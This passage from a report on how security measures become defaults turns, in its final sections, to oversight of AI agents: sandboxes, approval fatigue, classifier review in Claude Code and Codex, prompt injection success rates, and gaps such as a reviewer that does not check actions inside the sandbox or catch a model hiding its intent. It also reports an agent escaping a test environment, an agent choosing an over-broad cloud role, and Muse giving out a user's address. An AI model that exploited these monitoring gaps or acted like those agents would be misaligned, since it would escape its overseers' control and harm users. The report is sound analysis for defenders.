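| Running without root | Only if the image names another user | Only if the image or the pod's settings name another user |
| Memory and processor limits | None | None |
| Rules on what a container may ask for | None | Present, but at a level that allows everything |

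### Stronger isolation for strangers' code

A company that runs only its own programs may reasonably accept a shared kernel. The risk is greater for a cloud provider that runs many customers' code on one machine, because a customer who broke out of a container could read a competitor's data, and the provider would be blamed. Several providers therefore chose stronger isolation and made it part of the service.

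Google's gVisor, released in 2018, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute reimplements much of Linux in a programming language that rules out many common memory errors, and handles most system calls itself. Amazon's Firecracker, released the same year, runs each piece of customer code in a *micro-virtual machine*, which has its own kernel but imitates very little hardware, so it starts in a fraction of a second. Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. Cormack notes that Lambda also removes features from the kernel and lets no application run as root.

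Managed Kubernetes services usually give each customer separate virtual machines, so containers that share a kernel belong to the same customer. Within those machines, Kubernetes' own defaults often apply. According to a security benchmark for Google's service, reproduced by Trend Micro, the system-call filter is off by default "for historical reasons" and customers should switch it on. Google does apply the filter by default in Autopilot, the version of the service in which Google manages the machines.

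Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial platform based on Kubernetes, has had rules for pods since its first release, and Pod Security Policy was a stripped-down copy of them. OpenShift's restricted setting, which ordinary users get by default, runs each container under an arbitrary account without root privileges. Images built to run as root can fail there until someone adapts them. Kapelinski and colleagues' figures suggest that a great many popular images have never had to run without root.

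Stronger isolation has other drawbacks. A virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. Programs run more slowly under gVisor, and some may not work because it doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux. Frazelle adds that faults would be harder to track down under gVisor. She also doubts that it is any safer than Docker's defaults, citing research by James Bottomley in which gVisor used more system calls than a standard Docker container. But Frazelle was defending her own work, and the number of system calls is a crude measure of danger, since a single flawed call can be enough for an attacker.

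The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could write a reliable filter for unknown applications. According to gVisor's documentation, this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Frazelle replied that she had done it. But Docker's filter suits nearly every application because it blocks so little. A program that resizes photographs needs only a small part of what the filter allows, and Docker cannot know which part, just as Amazon cannot know which storage folder a backup program should use.

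Practical filters also can't block attacks on some kernel flaws. Cormack describes one from 2018 that an attacker could trigger using only system calls that ordinary programs need. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would have given the attacker control of the guest's kernel, but the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the host. Gurramkonda and colleagues conclude that running containers inside hardened virtual machines is often a practical compromise for systems with many customers.

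### Sandboxes for AI agents

AI agents pose much the same problem as code from strangers, because nobody knows in advance what program a model will write and run. Agent developers have adopted the cloud providers' solutions. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, runs them in Firecracker micro-virtual machines, and Amazon's AgentCore service gives each session its own micro-virtual machine. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that Google helped to launch in 2025, can use gVisor. An organisation that runs its agent in an ordinary pod instead gets the Kubernetes defaults, so the agent has no system-call filter and may well run as root. Yet agents can escape their environments, as OpenAI's did from a test environment in July 2026.

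Even a micro-virtual machine protects only the host and the other workloads running on it. An agent usually needs a network connection and some passwords or keys to do useful work. If one of those keys lets it delete customer records on another server, it can do so without escaping the sandbox.

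## Why did some security measures become defaults while others did not?

Docker turned on its system-call filter by default in the release that introduced it, but ten years later Kubernetes still leaves the filter off by default. The other measures have equally uneven histories. The table below compares the measures and includes two-step login at Google because its dates are unusually clear. The last column shows the number of years from the first available version to the default or mandate.

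| Measure | First available | What prompted the change | On by default | Required | Who acted | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | About 1994 | Attacks and surveillance news, then free certificates | In Chrome, October 2026 | US federal sites, June 2015 | Browser makers, hosting companies, Let's Encrypt, White House | 21 to the federal order, 32 to Chrome's default |
| Least privilege: block on public cloud storage | November 2018 | Repeated leaks | All new Amazon buckets, April 2023 | No | Amazon | About 4½ |
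| Least privilege: safer metadata service | November 2019 | Capital One breach | Servers launched by quick start, November 2023 | No | Amazon | 4 |
| Zero trust | Named in 2010 | SolarWinds attack | No | US federal agencies, May 2021 | White House | 11 to the order, 14 to the deadline |
| Container isolation: Docker's filter | March 2013 (Docker itself) | No particular incident | February 2016 | No | Docker's engineers | 3 |
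| Two-step login at Google | 2011 | Continuing password theft | 2021 | Cloud customers, 2025 | Google | 10 to the default, 14 to the requirement |

The intervals depend on when one starts counting. Unix could already partly isolate programs in 1979, and counting from then would make Docker's interval 37 years instead of three. The count for zero trust could just as well start in 2004, with the Jericho Forum.

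Docker and Amazon had an easier task than the people who wanted to encrypt the web, because each could change its own product without waiting for millions of site owners to act. But a single owner can still be slow. Google controlled its own login page and took ten years to change the default.

Three of the changes followed breaches. The zero trust order came five months after the SolarWinds disclosure. Amazon offered its safer metadata service four months after Capital One disclosed its loss, though only as an option. Snowflake made two-step login the default after a break-in. Small websites, by contrast, adopted encryption after its cost fell. Docker's filter followed neither a breach nor a price cut, but most users had no work to do because Docker had already done the testing.

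Other changes needed both a security scare and an easy way to adopt them. After leaks, Amazon built a setting that blocks public access to storage. It could become a default because it was free and few applications needed public buckets. On the web, scares led large companies to adopt HTTPS, and free certificates led most other sites to do the same. The zero trust order also fits this pattern if NIST's finished standard counts as making adoption easier.

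All these measures spread to some extent, so they are poor evidence about what stops a measure from spreading. Measures that stayed rare, spread late or disappeared are more informative.

### Signed names and signed routes

An attacker who forges a reply from DNS, the internet's directory of names, can send a visitor to the wrong server. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, prevents this with digital signatures. The domain's owner signs its entries, and the organisation that runs the parent domain, such as .com, publishes a record used to verify the owner's key. A *resolver*, the server that looks up names for users and is often run by their internet provider, checks the signatures.

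The top level of DNS has been signed since 2010, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts signature checking by resolvers at 36% in 2025 and properly signed domains at only 7%. According to CircleID, the 36% depends largely on which resolvers internet providers use, while the 7% reflects domain owners' choices. A lookup is protected only if the domain is signed and the resolver checks the signature. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's data for July to September 2026, 9.9% of lookups were for signed domains, but only 0.57% were protected end to end.

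Signing a domain with DNSSEC brings its owner little visible benefit and adds a serious risk. If the record at the parent domain is wrong, every resolver that checks signatures rejects the domain, and the fault can last until old copies of the record expire. Internet providers that check signatures also take a risk, because a site owner's mistake may cut their customers off from the site. APNIC (2025) found that some providers were still turning the checks on while others, including some in Norway and South Africa, were turning them off.

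APNIC compares setting up DNSSEC by hand to getting a web certificate before Let's Encrypt. Automation works in several national domains, including Switzerland's .ch and the Czech Republic's .cz. But .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of the world total, cannot use it without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. The IETF has since published guidelines meant to make approval easier.

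Payment can also help. In 2023 about 60% of names in the Dutch domain .nl had DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% in .com. APNIC Labs attributes the Dutch figure to incentives, some of them financial.

Signed internet routing has done much better. The internet consists of many separate networks, each of which announces the addresses it can deliver traffic to. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can pull in traffic meant for those addresses. RPKI, a system of signed records, lets the holder of a block of addresses state which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record.

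Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that about a third of routes had such records in 2022 and more than half did by May 2024. For routes that use IPv4, the older kind of internet address, APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the figure at 60.3% in February 2026, up about six percentage points in a year. China's national registry began publishing records for the big Chinese carriers in April, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81% in under four months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. A single record for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to almost 20,000. By July, about 66% of IPv4 routes worldwide had records, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

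The records only help if networks act on them, and much of the effect came from a few large companies. By spring 2024, all but one of the biggest backbone networks, which carry traffic between other networks, were rejecting false routes. Madory found that the average false route reached 24% fewer observation points in April 2024 than at the start of 2022. Backbone networks have their own reason to reject false routes, which send their customers' traffic to the wrong place.

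RPKI has also caused outages. In January 2024 an intruder logged into the account that Orange España used to manage its RPKI records, which had the password "ripeadmin", and altered the records so that the company's genuine routes looked false. Other networks then rejected those routes. A mistake in setting up North Korea's records took the whole country offline.

The risk of an outage therefore can't be the whole reason DNSSEC failed to spread. RPKI works well with partial adoption. If an address block has no record, other networks accept its routes as before, so a backbone could start rejecting false routes without cutting off networks that hadn't created records. (Pod Security Policy, by contrast, rejected every pod until somebody wrote a rule.) DNSSEC also tolerates unsigned domains, but one difference is that it has no equivalent of the backbones. No small group of companies could protect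 most domains, benefit from doing so and spare the owners the work.

Even RPKI has met a legal obstacle. ARIN, the registry for North America, fears lawsuits, so it makes networks accept a long agreement before they use its records. Some networks refuse, so records published through ARIN protect slightly fewer routes.

### Email senders did the minimum

Anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email. To counter this, a domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and have those servers sign each message (DKIM). A third measure, DMARC, checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. It also lets the owner publish a policy for messages that fail: take no action, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

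Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. The number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules, which took effect in February 2024. Anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts then had to use all three measures. In the first 60 days of 2024, 2.5 million domains adopted some of them. Unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024, according to Google's figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

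Google could impose these rules on senders because a business that emails its customers can hardly do without reaching Gmail users. Google also benefited, since its users got less spam and the senders did the work. It enforced the rules gradually and did not step up temporary and permanent rejections until November 2025.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the minimum DMARC policy at "none", which asks receivers to take no action against forged messages. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* cites a finding that 63% of senders with a DMARC policy were still at "none" in the second quarter of 2025. AutoSPF sells email authentication and has an interest in describing adoption as incomplete, but the figure is plausible because senders had little reason to exceed the minimum.

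A stricter rule led to near-universal adoption of DMARC among US civilian agencies. A 2017 directive required them to adopt DMARC and to set its policy to "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months and later passed 99%.

Agencies did far worse under CISA's later directive on cloud services than under the 2017 directive on DMARC, even though the government had no better means of punishing them in 2017. A DMARC policy is a public DNS record that a journalist or a rival agency can look up in seconds, whereas most cloud settings are visible only to insiders. Securing cloud services is also more work than publishing a few records, so public visibility explains only part of the difference.

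### Why browsers gave up on key pinning

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and an attacker who takes over one of them can obtain a certificate for almost any site. This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Engineers responded to that breach and similar ones with several new protections, including public key pinning, which became an internet standard in 2015. A website sent the browser a list of keys, and until the list expired, the browser would connect to the site only if its certificate led back to one of those keys.

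Pinning protected against false certificates, but if a site's owner lost the keys, or its certificate authority changed its own, browsers could block returning visitors from the site for weeks. The standard therefore required at least one backup key. *Measuring the Rapid Growth of HSTS and HPKP Deployments* (Petrov, Peskov and colleagues, 2017) found pinning on only 598 of the million most popular sites, and 13% of the sites that used it had too few keys. In the same survey, 41,235 sites used HSTS, a simpler setting that makes browsers use only HTTPS.

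In October 2017 a Chrome engineer announced that the browser would drop pinning. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) cited low use and the difficulty of choosing reliable keys. It also mentioned the risk of making a site unusable, and the risk that an attacker with a false certificate could pin their own keys, although nobody knew of a case. Google removed the feature in Chrome 72, and Firefox's developers announced in November 2019 that they would remove it too.

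In the discussion that followed, Phillip Hallam-Baker wrote that the low uptake was unsurprising because most site operators fear going offline much more than losing confidentiality. Another contributor thought two years was far too short a trial. HTTPS took a long time to spread, so that is a fair objection to using low adoption as a reason, but more time would not have made lockouts less likely.

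Chrome's preferred alternative was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. As critics pointed out, a log reveals a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, whereas pinning could have blocked it. But logging usually requires no work from the site owner. Amann, Gasser and colleagues scanned 193 million domains for *Mission Accomplished?* (2017) and found that only two of the protections added after the attacks on authorities had spread enough to improve the web's overall security: Certificate Transparency and a defence that stops attackers from forcing a connection back to an older version of TLS. More complex measures, including pinning, were rare and often set up incorrectly.

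### Required measures can be wrong or short-lived

For years many organisations made people change their passwords at fixed intervals, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. Researchers at the University of North Carolina then studied how people changed them. Schneier, in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, gives the example of "tarheels#1", which became "tArheels#1" and then "taRheels#1". Anyone who has stolen the first password can guess the next ones. People also tend to pick weaker passwords if they know they will soon have to replace them, according to NIST.

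Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded in *Why constantly changing your passwords may not improve security* that forced password changes annoyed people, helped less than experts had believed and might make some users less secure. An earlier edition of NIST's guidelines advised against requiring such changes. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), forbids requiring a change unless there is evidence that someone else has obtained the password.

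A measure can become standard without improving security. Forced password changes were easy to introduce and audit, which may be why they lasted so long. An auditor could confirm that passwords expired every 90 days but had no way to tell that the new ones were predictable.

A mandate can also disappear for political reasons. The 2021 executive order that started the federal zero trust programme also led to a White House rule in September 2022. Companies that sold software to the government had to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* recounts that the White House approved a common form in March 2024.

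*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the rule on 23 January 2026, on the grounds that it was unproven and burdensome, put compliance ahead of real security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, so the measure is optional again.

Some suppliers disagreed about how burdensome the attestation form was. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, an industry body, did not find it especially burdensome and mainly objected that it covered too few practices. SAFECode's view may not be typical, since companies with established security programmes could comply more easily than small suppliers.

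Rescinding the rule was easy because one White House memo can cancel another. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already withdrawn an order to write the form into federal procurement regulations, which would have taken longer to undo. The form also recorded a promise without changing the software. By contrast, if the White House cancelled the 2015 HTTPS order, federal websites would stay encrypted until somebody switched encryption off.

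### How much do incidents matter?

Political scientists have studied this question mostly outside computing. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. It closes quickly, so advocates need a solution ready beforehand.

The two federal breaches fit this account well, since a workable solution was ready after SolarWinds but not after the OPM breach. The theory is hard to test, though, because one can nearly always find a window after a policy has changed, while predicting which incidents will open one is much harder.

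In the 1990s, Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do obvious harm and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on policy depended greatly on whether an organised group was ready to use them. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals to promote, while hurricanes had much less of one.

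Data breaches often make poor focusing events. The harm may stay hidden for months and is spread thinly over millions of people, few of whom can trace a fraud to a particular company. Breach disclosure laws partly compensate by making companies tell the people affected. In theory, the fear of bad publicity leads companies to protect data better.

The evidence that data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft is mixed. American states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could look for a fall in identity theft after each one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used figures for 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft had found no statistically significant effect, as iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID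 theft?* reported, so the result seems sensitive to the data or the method. Even if the 6.1% estimate is right, it doesn't show that companies improved their security, because people who received a warning may have watched their bank accounts more carefully.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) compared the laws by what they required. Requiring companies to tell consumers had only a small effect. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that covered even low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%. People may have started ignoring warnings because they received too many about low-risk breaches, which resembles approval fatigue. The additional warnings may also have led people to report more of the thefts that occurred.

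Customers do not seem to punish companies much for security breaches. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined debit card payments at 302 Home Depot shops over 20 weeks. They compared 188 shops within three miles of a branch of its rival Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, reasoning that angry customers would leave mainly where they had an alternative nearby. They found no sign that the shops near a Lowe's lost business.

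The estimate for sales is imprecise and compatible with a fall of 15%. The estimate for customer visits is tighter and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The study also covers only one company, and people may react differently if a bank or a hospital loses their data. But the result is consistent with Kesari's finding that notifying a regulator did more than notifying consumers.

Insurers can also push companies to adopt security measures, because they pay when a customer suffers a break-in. Losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose sharply around 2020. Many insurers then began to refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless a company used two-step login for email, remote access and administrators' accounts. It is hard to say how much insurers contributed, because Microsoft and Google were changing their own defaults in the same years.

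Insurers also have trouble checking applicants' security, and often rely on what applicants write on a form, just as the government did with software suppliers. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use two-step login much more widely than it did, and the company agreed to give up the policy. Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack, which two-step login might have prevented.

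### Conditions that favour a default

The cases suggest that four conditions help a measure become a default or a lasting requirement. First, the measure is ready to use and requires little money or effort from whoever has to act. Second, someone who benefits from it controls a point where it can be enforced. Third, it causes users few outages and little loss of function. Fourth, outsiders can check whether others have complied. The table applies these conditions to nine measures. The entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

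| Measure | Ready and cheap | Control point whose owner gains | Little loss of function | Outsiders can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly universal |
| Two-step login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Default or required on large platforms |
| Docker's filter | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly | No | On by default |
| Email authentication | Yes | Yes | Yes at "none", less so at "reject" | Yes | Required of bulk senders, mostly at "none" |
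| Signed routes (RPKI) | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | About two-thirds of routes |
| Signed names (DNSSEC) | Not in .com | Weakly | Mistakes take domains offline | Yes | 7% of domains |
| Key pinning | Hard to set up safely | Weakly | Mistakes could lock visitors out | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Least privilege | No | No | No | Rarely | Mostly left to customers |
| Zero trust | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Required of US agencies, incomplete |

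The first three conditions broadly separate the successes from the failures, but the fourth, whether outsiders can check for the measure, does not. Anyone can check whether a domain uses DNSSEC, but that has not increased its adoption much. Outsiders cannot see whether a company's containers run with Docker's filter, yet the filter became standard because Docker could switch it on itself. Outside checks matter mainly when an authority orders other people to do the work. For example, federal agencies did well on email policies, which are public, and much less well on zero trust, which is mostly hidden from outsiders.

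A control point isn't enough by itself to make a security measure the default. Kubernetes could have turned on the system-call filter for new clusters, as Docker did, but it left the testing to each administrator. Someone has to accept the work and complaints that come with a new default, and a company is more willing to do so if it gets some of the benefit.

The same incidents led to both lasting measures and failures, so an incident is not among the conditions. Attacks on certificate authorities led to Certificate Transparency, which spread, and key pinning, which browsers dropped. SolarWinds led to the zero trust programme, which is still running, and to the form for software suppliers, which the government no longer requires. A breach can determine when people act, and it may well have been necessary for the zero trust order. Whether a measure lasts seems to depend more on its cost and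 who has to do the work.

All of this is weak evidence. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, so we can't tell which conditions are essential. The conditions also come from the cases they are meant to explain, so a good fit is unsurprising. A fair test would need security measures that weren't used to derive the conditions.

The cases are also not independent. Google had a large part in web encryption, two-step login, email authentication and the end of key pinning, and it was an early user of zero trust. The apparent general rule about control points may therefore partly reflect the influence of one rich company with a popular browser and email service. The choice of cases is probably also biased, because researchers mostly measure things that people use. A protection that almost nobody tried would have left few papers and no adoption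 figures, so the list of failures is almost certainly too short.

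## Which kinds of agent oversight are already on by default?

Among the AI agents on sale in late 2026, isolation and automated monitoring are increasingly on by default, while human approval is becoming less common as a default. Human approval was the standard safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, until Anthropic began replacing it with review by a second AI model in August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still asks for human approval by default. Personal agents, which handle errands such as email and shopping, are newer. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots both launched in September 2026.

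### Limited permissions and isolation

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex on a user's own computer can by default read files, edit those in the current project folder and run commands there, but it cannot use the network. These settings are for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files so that a programmer can undo a bad edit. For other folders, OpenAI recommends read-only access.

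The limits on reading are looser. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's guide, notes that Codex can read files anywhere on the computer, including a file of passwords outside the project. With the network off, Codex can't easily send the passwords anywhere, but a user who turns the network on to download software removes that protection.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex, in its default mode, automatically applies a sandbox through which the operating system enforces these limits. Vaughan reports that since a version released in summer 2026, the Linux sandbox has refused access whenever it can't determine whether a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder would have called this a fail-safe default. But users can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option, nicknamed "yolo".

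Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as an option for users who tire of prompts, and calls it "high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring. So by default, Claude Code relies mainly on reviewing actions, while Codex relies mainly on confining them. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that approval determines whether an action can run without confirmation, and a sandbox determines which resources it can reach once it runs. A mistaken approval therefore does more damage without a sandbox.

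Agents that run on their maker's computers have stronger isolation. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, offline unless the user enables internet access, and OpenAI removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts. Each dot, OpenAI's name for a single agent, has its own computer. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that every Muse user gets a separate virtual machine, with the agent in a container inside it. Root in that container is an unprivileged account on the host, a protection that Docker and Kubernetes leave off by default. The agent never sees the user's real passwords, so if a malicious web page took control of it, the agent might misuse the user's email account for a while but could not reveal the password.

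This isolation is built into these services, as it is in other cloud services that run strangers' code, so users don't have to turn it on.

Isolating a personal agent does not settle which accounts it should have access to. Users choose which apps to connect, so the agent starts with little access, but a connected email account may contain years of bank statements and medical letters. OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, that the agent itself, Dots, was "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", the version for large organisations.

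### How approval prompts work, and why people stop reading them

In Claude Code's manual mode, a permission prompt works like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system.
2. Claude Code, the ordinary software around the model, compares the action with the user's rules. Some rules block certain actions and others allow them in advance.
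3. If no rule settles the matter and the action would edit a file, run a command or use the network, Claude Code usually stops and shows it to the user.
4. The user accepts it, refuses it, or accepts it and asks not to see such prompts again.

Agents can ask users for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share accepted at 97%.

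A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the actions are harmless and a careful reader would accept them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic's data on plans are a little more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do read some of what they see. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

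The best evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

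The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Neither effect easily explains the drop during long sessions, which is what approval fatigue would produce.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which is close to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

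OpenAI noticed the same habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

### A second model reviews the actions

Both companies responded by having another AI model do the reviewing. Anthropic first offered this "auto mode" as an optional research preview. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans, and it stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. By November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan and for those run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's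 clouds. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, and administrators elsewhere can turn auto mode off.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called the classifier examines an action before it runs and blocks it if it looks destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems. For example, it blocks downloading a program and running it immediately. The classifier also reviews actions that the user's broadest rules, such as one allowing any Python program, would have let through. If it blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code doesn't run the action.

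Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to the testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had accepted 800 of the commands it blocked and refused six that it allowed. Both the testers and the classifier allowed the other 110 commands, about a tenth of the total.

An example from Anthropic's own offices resembles the over-powerful role at Capital One. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch. An employee reading quickly might have approved the broader role, because either role would have made the billing page work.

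Other, weaker evidence points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people who choose manual approval may be working on riskier systems. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

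A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no permission checks. Because the main models already resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

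In Codex, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. Some of that difference may come from the sandbox, which Auto-review keeps and full access removes. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so it isn't a reliable ranking of the two products. But it suggests that a second layer matters more when the main model is easier to fool.

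### Why Codex still asks a person

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, handles only requests to do something outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and the other three ended with a question to the user, which is how OpenAI arrives at its figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

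The sandbox therefore removed far more prompts than the reviewing model did. Its limits also don't depend on a model's judgement, whereas Auto-review failed to block about a tenth of OpenAI's test cases in which an overeager agent went too far, for instance by deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

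According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, approval requests went to the user by default. In August, a new option let people using Codex from the command line turn on automatic review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*), but it remained off by default. OpenAI had less need to change the default because its sandbox already spared users most approval requests.

Both companies have a commercial reason to reduce the number of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Most of the security measures in earlier sections slowed users down or inconvenienced them. Automated review saves users time compared with manual approval, which probably explains how it went from a preview to a default so quickly. Because of that time saving, Anthropic would have wanted fewer prompts even if the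 safety results had been less favourable.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The default is stricter when another program starts Claude Code and runs it unattended. Claude Code then begins in manual mode and, because nobody is there to respond, refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### Personal agents ask about fewer things

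Muse combines automated and human review. Every action it takes in the outside world goes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. Separate models check for prompt injection. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news site, reports that Sentinel stops Muse before it transfers money, completes a purchase or sends an email, and asks the user to confirm on their phone or another device.

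OpenAI's agents also work within limits their users define and go through a separate check before they act, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

Asking only about serious actions should reduce approval fatigue, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are serious. A few weeks after the launch of Muse, a user named Matt Robb asked it to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. It agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a collection without Robb realising that anyone was coming. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reports that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or already had Robb's authorisation. If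 it did have authorisation, the approval step worked as designed and still failed to tell Robb what would happen. Giving out an address is also harder to classify than a payment, because it is a normal part of selling something like a sofa.

### Logs and stop controls

A case like Robb's is easier to settle if there is a record of what the user approved. Muse has an audit log, according to the technology site Gear Live (2026). The Codex app lists each automatic review with its outcome and sometimes an estimate of the risk. But these reviews cover only requests to leave the sandbox, so the list is not a full history of what Codex did.

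Some safeguards interrupt coding agents automatically. Codex halts a task after Auto-review rejects several of its requests, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Both depend on the reviewing model detecting a problem. A company's administrators can also turn off auto mode for everyone, including in sessions already under way. Those sessions then continue with human approval rather than stopping.

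A programmer can always close the window a coding agent is running in. But personal agents work in the background on a computer in the cloud, so putting down the phone presumably doesn't stop them. They need their own stop control, which should also cut off the agent's access to connected accounts.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The broadest survey of the field is still the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues. It covers 30 agents, of which 12 were chat products, five controlled a web browser and 13 were business platforms. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30, and 23 had no published testing by an outside organisation. Only four had a *system card* (a document on a system's risks and tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety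 evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

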